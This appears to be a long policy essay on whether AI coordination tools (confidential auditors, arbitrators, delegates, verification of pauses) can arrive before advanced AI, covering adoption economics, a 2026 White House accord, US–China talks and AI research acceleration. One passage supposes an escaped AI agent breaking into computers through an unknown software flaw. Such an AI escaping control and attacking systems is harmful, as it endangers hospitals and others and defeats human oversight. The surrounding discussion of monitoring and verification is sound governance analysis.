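Other proposals for surviving the arrival of advanced AI rely on different things, and the tools could support each of them:

| Route | What has to go right | How it could fail | What the tools could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned superintelligence first | Developers learn to align it before anyone builds a dangerous one | Alignment fails, or the system obeys someone with bad aims | Agreement on its goals and on who controls it |
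| A single controlling authority | One project leads by enough to set the pace | The project becomes a dictatorship | Outside oversight and promises that rivals can check |
| A long enforced pause | Every country able to build advanced AI stops | Secret projects, open defection or countries that never join | Easier negotiation and more reliable checks |

Society would still need coordination if alignment succeeded. Nielsen argues that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if a tyrant or a doomsday cult controlled it. Douglas thinks society needs some uplift anyway to make good use of very powerful AI. He calls his route very hard, but not obviously harder than aligning powerful AI, and thinks the two are probably complementary.

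A single authority would coordinate more quickly, since it would not have to persuade its rivals. AI might also weaken the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central control, which was that planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, show how AI could change this by recording knowledge that people used to carry in their heads and by processing far more of it.

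Douglas notes that a dictatorship or a misaligned AI could easily make civilisation coherent, and that the difficult part is keeping it good. Ammann worries equally about one actor dominating everyone else and about competition eroding what people value. She sees voluntary coalitions, supported by coordination technology, as a narrow path between the two. This assumes that AI progress stays fairly gradual and that defence is easier than attack. Forethought suggests making new global institutions explicitly temporary. Intelsat, the international satellite project, began with interim agreements, which helped to bring other countries in. A time limit is useful only if members still have the power to enforce it when it expires.

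The tools fit most naturally with a pause. Imagining the Digital Future (2026) published a call by another researcher who co-wrote the disempowerment work for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. This researcher thinks other measures may reduce the risk of extinction, but not to an acceptable level. Such a ban would need negotiation, monitoring and credible penalties.

It would also need decisions that better tools cannot make. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists unanswered questions about how governments should respond to a suspected breach and how they could calm a crisis. The draft treaty would begin with transparency and build up to a full ban, but its authors acknowledge that detecting secret violations does not stop a country from violating the ban openly. The treaty would also restrict some research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*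 (2026) notes that this might have to include methods for spreading training across many sites, which would make training harder to monitor.

Douglas says that enough uplift would let society sidestep the alignment problem for as long as necessary. But if nobody can align superintelligence, sidestepping the problem means not building it, so his route would still include a pause. A competent society would choose that pause and keep choosing it, so it might last longer than one that a few governments imposed.

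A pause that bans more capable general models could also leave its own inspectors and negotiators with weaker tools than they need. Douglas thinks models from 2025 may already be good enough for the tools that everyone needs to use, but international coordination and oversight of laboratories may require stronger AI.

In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, 80,000 Hours says it would like only a few hundred people to work on AI tools for decision making for now, because the field is immature and could do harm. That is a much smaller commitment than prioritising these tools over alignment, and it does not require believing in a tipping point. For example, a better auditor could help Alder and Birch keep a 90-day pause even if society never became competent enough to remove most of the danger.

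## Who would adopt the tools, and what holds adoption back

Somebody would have to pay for the auditor that Alder and Birch need. Suppose it costs $500 million to build, a pause they can rely on is worth $100 million to each company, and the lower risk is worth $50 billion to everyone else. The auditor is worth about a hundred times its cost, but the two companies would together lose $300 million if they paid for it, and everyone else has no easy way to send them the money.

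In Forethought's account, businesses have clear reasons to buy cheaper facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and networking, because they keep much of what they save. Forethought expects adoption to lag in two other areas. One is use by governments and society at large, including diplomacy and decisions that involve whole populations. The other is confidential monitoring and the oversight of institutions, which may need large upfront investments, while many of the benefits go to people who aren't customers. Most of the uses that matter for preventing a catastrophe fall in these two areas.

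Facilitation, negotiation and arbitration could also use a lot of computing power, so wealthy organisations may get the best versions first. A developer with a team of AI delegates could settle terms with landowners, lenders and the power company before a town's residents had organised a response.

Commercial demand will solve some of the public's problems. Forethought expects companies to pay for AI that can check huge numbers of records with very few false alarms, which oversight bodies also need. But states need software that can withstand a foreign intelligence service. Ordinary customers are least likely to pay for that level of security, because software that checks a retailer's accounts doesn't need it.

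| User | Who pays | Who else benefits | What the user must trust | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | The firms making a deal | Customers, unless the firms collude | A neutral provider and courts that will enforce the result | Forecasting services; AI drafts of construction awards, with human review |
| Individuals | The user, a business or a subsidy | People they deal with | That a delegate knows their wishes and serves them | Forecasting tools; small trials of delegates |
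| Governments and courts | Taxpayers | Citizens | Accuracy, fair procedure and legal authority | Summaries of public consultations |
| Rival AI developers | The developers | Everyone at risk from a race | An auditor that nobody can fool and that won't leak | Pledges to hire outside auditors |
| Rival states | Governments | Almost everyone | Equipment that a rival's spies may have attacked | An agreement to set up an incident channel |

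### Firms and individual users

A firm can start by letting an AI arbitrator settle small disputes. In a $500 dispute over a late delivery, a bad decision costs the firm $500 at most. For larger sums, people need strong confidence that the arbitrator is impartial before they agree to be bound by its decisions, and they need courts to respect those decisions. Forethought suggests working with or buying an existing arbitration or auditing firm, which already has clients who trust it, and automating parts of its work.

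Individuals must consider who supplies their delegate. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them, and say much will depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several. A marketplace that gives shoppers a free delegate has a reason to steer them towards its own goods. An independent delegate could compare several marketplaces, but only if those marketplaces give it access.

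One of Krier's examples shows how a business might pay for an individual to use an agent. A health insurer's agent looks at a customer's eating habits, estimates what they will cost the insurer, and offers a lower premium if the customer's own agent will discourage sugary purchases. A soft drink company's agent might respond with a discount on a healthier drink. Some customers would gain, but they would have to show their eating habits to a company that could use the same information to raise their premiums, and people who refused might pay more.

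Krier expects competition to protect users, partly because changing providers will be very easy. This is hard to reconcile with his hope that delegates will learn their users' preferences over a long time, because a user who switched would lose what the old delegate had learned. A legal right to transfer that information to a new provider would make his argument much stronger.

Experiments suggest that people are more willing to take advice from AI than to give it authority, though nearly half of those in Anthropic's trial market would pay for an AI delegate to trade things like snowboards. The stakes were small and the trial market's participants were enthusiastic volunteers, so the results are a poor guide to how the public would react to an AI that mediated a tax reform. Unlike someone who dislikes a shopping delegate, someone who loses from a tax reform can't opt out.

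Good results may not be enough to win people over. Krier cites research in which users wanted a negotiating agent to use their tactics, respect their ethical limits and protect the reputation they wanted to have. An agent that got a better price by being rude to a neighbour would not give these users what they wanted.

### When both sides need the tool

A forecasting tool can help someone even if nobody else uses it, but automated negotiation helps only if the other side takes part. If people meet at random and 10% of them have the tool, both sides have it in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs. At 50% adoption, both sides have it in 25% of pairs, and adoption must reach about 71% before both sides have it in half of all pairs.

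Suppose a firm makes 100 deals a year, and a $1,000 subscription saves it $50 on every deal where the other side also subscribes. It needs 20 such deals to break even, so subscribing pays only if at least 20% of other firms subscribe too. Below that level, subscribers lose money and leave, which gives the rest less reason to stay. Above it, each new subscriber makes the service more attractive to others.

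Background networking has the same problem, and Forethought advises starting with a niche. Suppose 100 firms out of 1,000 belong to one trade and make half their deals with each other. If all 100 subscribe, the tool covers 50 of each firm's deals instead of about ten, and saves each firm $2,500. Adoption is still only 10%, but the tool covers 5% of all deals instead of 1%.

A provider can also start with a tool that is useful even if only one side has it. Forethought suggests an app that helps people think through their own negotiating position, without any AI communicating with another. Once enough people used it, the provider could offer to connect them.

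Rival AI developers can't start with only the companies that like the idea, because all of them need to take part. If six companies each had an independent 80% chance of accepting a shared auditor, there would be only a 26% chance that all six accepted. An assurance contract, which binds each company only if the others sign too, would improve the odds if some companies refuse only because they fear being inspected alone. It wouldn't persuade a company that has something to hide.

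### Governments and courts

Taxpayers pay for public tools, but officials decide which ones to buy. Officials can save weeks of work by buying software to summarise 10,000 consultation responses, as Cambridge and Warren County found. But software that compares their department's press releases with its internal records would mostly cause them trouble. The public may gain more from the second kind of software, which is a reason not to leave the choice to the department.

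One of Forethought's projects would track whether agencies' claims about their spending and performance match published statistics, budgets and their own earlier statements. A newspaper or charity could run it without the agencies' permission. It would miss anything that appears only in internal records, but repeated discrepancies might build public support for giving an oversight body access to those records.

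Courts must meet a stricter standard than private arbitrators. Two companies can agree to accept an AI's occasional mistakes in return for a quick decision, but a defendant usually hasn't agreed to anything. Judges will sooner have to decide whether to uphold decisions that private parties have asked an AI to make. Somebody has to bring the first test case and risk losing. An arbitration provider could cover the costs, since a favourable ruling would help it sell the service.

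### The White House Accord

The leading AI developers have now accepted outside auditing in principle. On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should also check it, and an independent board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems.

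The accord came without deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company will form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

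The arrangement is entirely voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

None of the four layers calls for an AI auditor, a secure enclave or money in escrow. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. An auditor under the accord reports to the board of the company it examines, about that company's own controls. Alder needs an auditor that reports to both Alder and Birch and answers a question both companies chose. If Birch's auditor found nothing wrong, Alder would learn little, because it wouldn't know how hard the auditor had looked. The four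 layers also don't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so there is no pause for an auditor to verify.

The accord could still lead to the tools being adopted. Its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to choose a few questions that every auditor must answer. A confidential AI auditor could later take over answering the questions that involve trade secrets.

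The task force may lead to a legal duty for AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter proposes examining whether to require this. The task force has 120 days to report to the president. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised the task force for lacking a durable strategy with congressional backing.

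### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In late September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI".

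In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the American state-funded broadcaster Voice of America, specialists describe what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, which is close to what the American task force is considering. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and would probably need technical staff. An AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be one likely trigger for an alert. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how it protected sensitive information.

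Structured transparency could help with that last requirement. Suppose an American AI agent escapes and starts breaking into computers through an unknown flaw in a widely used program. China would want to know whether its hospitals run that program, but a full warning would also reveal the flaw to China's hackers. A system that both sides trusted could compare the attack with a confidential list of the hospitals' software and report only which hospitals were in danger. The governments' announced terms don't go this far, but they create a need that such a tool could meet.

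The November talks produced broader promises. Before the talks, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

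TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military promise. They would also have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. The promise may be harder to verify than a pause in training, because a power meter can show whether chips are running but not whether an officer thought about a recommendation before approving it.

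Trump also announced "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety. But Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying in the same week that "whoever wins SI wins". Three days before the meeting, the United States had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

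Better tools might not change the American position much. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, even though Chinese models had consistently tested behind American ones over the previous year. Qian attributes this to anxiety about losing, which leads people to seize on any sign that China is catching up. If so, a more accurate estimate of the gap would do little to settle whether the United States can slow down. It might help more to get officials to say in advance what lead would be large enough, which would make it harder for them to dismiss a later measurement.

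The United States may also be able to do more alone than its officials assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely. An American slowdown would give Chinese companies less to copy, so the article concludes that the United States could probably slow down and keep its lead without a deal with China. American companies would still need common rules, but the government could enforce these through ordinary law. A moderate slowdown would then not require verification between rival states, which is the hardest kind. A halt lasting years probably would, since China could eventually catch up.

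Robert Trager, who studies international AI governance, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of development. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which a Greek site published in translation, Trager (2026; *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*) proposes a new international body to set AI standards, modelled on the boards that govern global finance. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that Chinese companies are finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue, so they may be more receptive to such a body than before. The body could define what counts as a training run or a serious incident. Any inspection software would need those definitions, and rivals can write them before they trust each other enough to allow inspections.

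### Ways to get started

Krier expects people to begin with delegates that share out household chores or negotiate over the office thermostat. If these work, people might trust similar systems with parking disputes, then planning conflicts, and perhaps one day disputes between states. Forethought also recommends low-stakes pilots, which are an easy way to find confusing screens and badly worded questions.

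However, a good record on small disputes is weak evidence about large ones. If a system handles 300 disputes without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That rate would be acceptable where errors matter little, but alarming for a treaty that required thousands of rulings. Small disputes also give people little reason to attack the system, so pilots for serious uses need people who are rewarded for breaking it, as ARIA plans for its Arena.

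Running a tool alongside an existing procedure, as Forethought suggests for arbitration, tests it on real cases without binding anyone to its decisions. The organisers would need a second human arbitrator to decide some of the same cases, because if the AI agreed with the first human 80% of the time, two humans might agree no more often. The main weakness of such a trial is that it doesn't test how well the AI copes with deception, since nobody has a reason to deceive an arbitrator whose decision doesn't count.

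The accord's outside auditors could run a trial like this in 2027. With a company's permission, an auditor could give an AI system the same records that the auditor's staff were examining, then publish how often the AI and the staff disagreed and which turned out to be right. The company could plant a few false records to see whether either noticed. No rival would have to rely on the AI's answers yet, and the results would help Alder and Birch decide whether to rely on them later.

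Open code would help with trust, since rivals are unlikely to accept an inspector whose program they can't read. But it makes private copies easy, and reading it can't reveal how a language model will judge a difficult case. For the riskiest tools, developers could publish the design and test results but show the full code only to the parties and independent examiners. The public would have less assurance than with open code, but copying would be harder.

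Krier proposes vouchers for people who can't afford a delegate, and compares them to Sweden's school vouchers, where the state pays and families choose the school. He would give generous credit for taking part in democratic decisions and for choices about healthcare or education, but none for arguments over garage parking. He recognises that a government that decides what is essential is doing some of the central planning he wants to avoid. His compromise is a basic allowance that people can spend as they like, with extra support for democratic and legal uses.

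Vouchers won't pay for a shared auditor, because each person would sensibly spend theirs on their own delegate. Forethought therefore looks to governments and charities to fund confidential monitoring directly. In the $500 million auditor example, a grant of slightly more than $300 million would make the auditor worth buying for Alder and Birch. The grant would be less than 1% of what the rest of the world stands to gain.

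## Whether the tools can arrive before advanced AI

A protective tool has to be in use before the danger it protects against arrives. Developers must build it, the users who matter must come to trust it, and it must then spread among them. Suppose the auditor that Alder and Birch need takes eight months to build, six to gain trust and six to spread. If each step starts when the previous one ends, the companies will have the auditor in use in 20 months.

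OpenAI hopes to have something more powerful sooner than that. *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports that the company has built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months from early December 2026. Such a system would work under human supervision and might be no use at law or diplomacy, so it would not necessarily count as advanced AI. But it could bring advanced AI sooner by speeding up research.

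### How much time is left

Some of the strongest evidence of faster progress concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure prediction error as loss, so lower loss means better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures OpenAI published for its own models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February, it has fallen seven times as fast, at about 0.156 a year.

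In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

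The new rate comes from less than a year of data and may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Pachocki's explanation partly fits this, since he credits long-term research and investment in computing power more than automation. But he also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, and that an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

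METR, the nonprofit that published the analysis of OpenAI's loss figures, also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result: since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

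Outsiders can't check that 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation, that Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and then stayed at the new speed.

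If gw and nostalgebraist are right, there is less reason to expect the pace to keep rising. But anyone building an auditor would still have to keep up with models that improve about twice as fast as before.

Google's evidence on whether AI is speeding up its AI research is mixed. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an October safety report in which Google DeepMind found no significant overall speed-up. The company's index of model ability had risen about 30% faster since April than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 88% of code changes still needed human work. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that a few weeks later DeepMind's chief credited recent gains to AI that helps to develop its successors.

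AI agents also remain much weaker at open-ended research than at tasks with a clear measure of success. In open-ended work, researchers often can't tell at first whether an idea is succeeding, so they have to test promising ideas and sometimes backtrack. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

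But the gap is closing quickly in ordinary research work. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that agents working alone completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March.

Forecasts differ by years, partly because they are about different events. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, would begin in 3 to 12 months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, gave a median estimate of three years until AI reaches human level in all areas.

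In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam expects AI progress to be rapid but not runaway. He estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he says that the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than influential forecasts had projected.

Planning for only one of these dates would be a mistake. A tool that is ready in six months would be useful under most of the forecasts, but one that takes five years would arrive in time only if AI progress slows, either on its own or because people slow it deliberately.

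OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how they might do that. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a level of loss that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He warns that loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so a company could respect a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable. Alder and Birch would also need a way to check each other's figures, so an agreement would give the tools more time to arrive but would also depend on some of those tools.

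### How long similar systems took

Earlier systems took anything from seven months to 20 years to get from a first trial or decision to real use:

| System | Start | Wide or official use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polis, for online deliberation | Work began in 2012 | Taiwan's government used it to discuss Uber in 2015 | 3 years |
| Community Notes | A pilot began in January 2021 | All American users could see notes by October 2022 | 21 months |
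| eBay's online dispute resolution | A university ran a pilot in 1999 | eBay handled tens of millions of disputes a year by about 2010 | About 10 years |
| British Columbia's online tribunal | The province passed a law in 2012 | The tribunal opened in 2016 | 4 years |
| Inspections under the US–Soviet missile treaty | The leaders signed in December 1987 | Inspections began in July 1988 | 7 months |
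| Monitoring of nuclear tests | An international expert group began work in 1976 | Countries signed a treaty in 1996 | 20 years |

The delay depended heavily on who had to agree. Twitter owned the website where Community Notes appeared, so it could show them to everyone as soon as it chose. The Canadian tribunal had to wait for rules, staff and software even after the province passed the law.

The two arms-control cases show how much political will matters. Negotiations over a missile treaty began in 1981, but once Reagan and Gorbachev wanted one, inspectors were at work within seven months of the signing. Scientists spent two decades preparing to monitor a treaty on nuclear tests that has still not entered into force. Their monitoring network is running and has detected North Korea's tests. A tool can be useful before it has full legal backing, but the countries that built it must be willing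 to pay for it in the meantime.

Official adoption does not guarantee that people will use a system. The European Union opened a website for consumer disputes in 2016 and closed it in 2025 because few people used it to settle anything. The examples in the table are also ones that people remember. Many other pilots led to nothing, so typical delays are probably longer than those in the table.

AI can shorten some of the work, such as by writing an auditor's code in days and testing it on thousands of forged records in a week. But it can't make a parliament meet sooner, and officials who distrust an auditor may want to watch it for a year, however quickly its developers built it.

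### What each tool still needs

| Tool | What works now | What must become more reliable | Whether it needs a law or treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Short-range questions | Conditional and long-range questions | No |
| Community notes | Notes on X, many of them by AI | Speed, and checks on AI writers' accuracy | No |
| Group facilitation | Summaries, and joint statements by small groups | Specific proposals from large groups | Only to make the results binding |
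| AI delegates | Small trades | Learning what people want | Perhaps, to settle who is liable |
| AI arbitration | Drafts for human arbitrators | Judging conflicting evidence | Yes, in places that require a human arbitrator |
| Automatic escrow | Payments triggered by digital events | Information about physical events | No for companies, but states can seize deposits |
| Confidential checks between rivals | Small demonstrations | Resistance to spies and forged records | A contract for companies, a treaty for states |
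| Oversight of public institutions | Comparing claims with available records | Keeping false alarms very rare | Yes, for continuous access to internal records |
| Human-empowering assistants | Trials of tutors and coding assistants | Lasting benefits to users | No |

The tools that work best now would help Alder and Birch understand and discuss the danger. Tools to stop either company from cheating are much less ready. Harack and colleagues thought that reliable checks on data centres were possible within five years of serious effort. Even if that effort began today, the five years would end well after March 2028.

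Alder and Birch could save time by signing a private contract instead of waiting for a treaty. They could also overlap the three steps by agreeing on the auditor's questions and preparing their data centres while engineers build the auditor. The auditor would then be ready in 14 months instead of 20, just before OpenAI's target date, with almost no room for delays.

### Speeding up protective tools

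Differential acceleration means speeding up protective applications of AI relative to dangerous ones, rather than slowing AI as a whole. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt made the case for it in a 2025 essay for Forethought and described four ways to do it. They argue that a single group can often speed up work on a helpful tool, whereas delaying a harmful one may require many others to agree.

AI improves fastest at tasks that a computer can score. People could therefore help improve negotiating software by publishing a test of how good its deals are, and help build AI advisers that prevent disastrous decisions by collecting records of past mistakes.

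An experiment by Anthropic shows how much a clear score can help AI agents do research. The task was to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which resembles the problem of people supervising AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

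Few problems in diplomacy have such a score. A test could measure whether a simulated Alder and Birch both gain from a deal, but the real companies might reject the same deal because their chief executives dislike each other. The method will help most with tasks that have right answers, such as finding forged records.

**Scaffolding** is the software around a model that divides up a task, supplies information and checks the results. The best AI forecasters already use it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think scaffolding can be worth building even if the next model makes it unnecessary, as long as the extra ability comes at a critical time.

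**Computing power.** As AI does more of the research, the supply of chips will increasingly determine which projects advance. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want company leaders and governments to reserve some chips for protective work. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that a good time to do this is when chips become free, before other projects take them. New security rules cut the computing power for some training experiments with its Astra models by 59% in a week, and experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A pause between Alder and Birch would also free chips, and the agreement could assign some of them to auditing and safety research before the companies found other uses for them.

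Some barriers to using these tools lie outside AI. A tool may work well enough but have a confusing interface, no trusted brand, or poor privacy protection. An oversight body may also keep its records in a form that software cannot read. People can start fixing these problems now, without waiting for progress in AI.

### Why a few months can matter

Suppose the best guess is that a protective tool will arrive six months after the danger, but the gap could easily be a year longer or shorter. If the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 months, the tool has a 31% chance of arriving first. Speeding up the tool's arrival by six months raises that chance to 50%.

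The same six months are worth much less when the race is not close:

| Expected arrival of the tool | Chance that it comes first | Chance after a six-month speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the danger | 84% | 93% |
| 6 months after | 31% | 50% |
| 18 months after | 7% | 16% |
| 36 months after | 0.1% | 0.6% |

People with limited time should therefore look for tools likely to arrive at about the same time as the danger they address, and work on whatever is delaying those tools. If Alder and Birch's auditor is delayed by the need for permission to enter a data centre, finishing its code six months early will not bring it into use any sooner.

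The calculation assumes a single dangerous event and a tool that is either ready or not. In practice, a partly reliable auditor may be useful from the start, and one that arrives late may still help with the next danger. But a tool can also arrive before the danger and fail, so these figures are not probabilities of avoiding catastrophe.

### Would the tools arrive anyway?

Companies will build many of these tools for profit, which leaves less for anyone else to speed up. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept this, and think outsiders might speed up the most obviously profitable applications by only weeks or months, but those with weaker incentives or less obvious uses by many months or even years. A charity that funded one more forecasting start-up would probably change little, because several companies already compete to sell forecasts. It could do much more by funding tools for confidential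 checks between rivals, which have few paying customers.

Better models may also make today's work obsolete. An engineer might spend half a year writing software to help a model keep track of a long negotiation, only for the next model not to need it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt agree that waiting is sometimes sensible. But good test cases and court rulings that uphold an AI's decision remain useful when the model changes. Trust in the auditor is less durable, because its new model may make different mistakes. A standard test that takes a day to run would let Alder and Birch measure the new error rates without running a new trial each time.

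A more serious worry is that the work could speed up AI in general. If building the tool six months sooner also brought the danger forward by one month, the tool's chance of coming first would rise from 31% to 47% instead of 50%, so the project would still look worthwhile. But every other defence would also have a month less. If a defence was already expected to be six months late, its chance of coming first would fall from 31% to 28%. A project that did this to several important defences could do more harm than good.

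This risk is small for software that helps a town discuss its roads. It is much greater for automated research, because the same system can often work on both safety and capability. OpenAI presents this as an advantage of its automated researcher, which could also do safety research. But Pachocki does not expect AI to contribute to alignment and monitoring fast enough to make the full potential speed-up in pretraining safe.

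A commenter on *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* asked whether the plan depended on AI improving slowly enough for good tools to become cheap and widespread first. Douglas agreed that it would fail if progress were very fast, but gave two reasons it might work at the pace he saw in 2025. People were getting far less out of existing models than they could, so much of the benefit did not depend on new ones. The uses that might need stronger AI, such as international negotiation and oversight of laboratories, would need only a few users.

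His first reason is stronger now, because models have improved a lot since then and the tools have spread slowly. The second is only partly convincing. A tool with few users doesn't have to spread through a whole population, and a small group can move quickly, as the companies in the White House accord did when they agreed to hire outside auditors within about three months of signing. But any one of those users can stop it. The nuclear test-ban treaty also depended on a small group of governments, and some of them have blocked it for 30 years.

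Douglas also suggested trying out weaker versions in advance. If Alder and Birch ran a simple check on last month's electricity use, they would learn who must approve an auditor's access and how to handle a disputed result. These questions are likely to take just as long to work out with a better model.

### Who is building them, and with how much money

In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit that helps people start new organisations, ran the *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* to bring more people into the field. It offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October, with expert advice and an office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fellows would design and prototype tools for coordination or for understanding complicated situations, then present them to possible funders. The foundation was also willing to help some of them launch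 organisations afterwards. The announcement predates any results and sets no target for them, so it is evidence of interest in the field rather than of progress. Fellows could build a prototype in 12 weeks, but they would need longer to earn the trust of a government or a rival company.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wanted a much larger effort. In March 2025 they suggested that about 30% of the people working to reduce existential risk should already be focusing on applications like these, and that more than half might do so once the applications became important.

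The largest single sum described here is the £49.8 million for ARIA's programme, whose testing ground will not open until 2027. Mint reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, will spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other initiatives. At that rate, Alphabet spends the equivalent of the programme's whole budget about every three hours.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Alphabet expects to earn its money back and some of its data centres will run the protective tools. But it shows that money need not be the obstacle. Paying 1,000 people $200,000 each to work on the tools for a year would cost as much as Alphabet spends in nine hours, and the $500 million auditor that Alder and Birch could not justify buying would cost less than Alphabet spends in a day.
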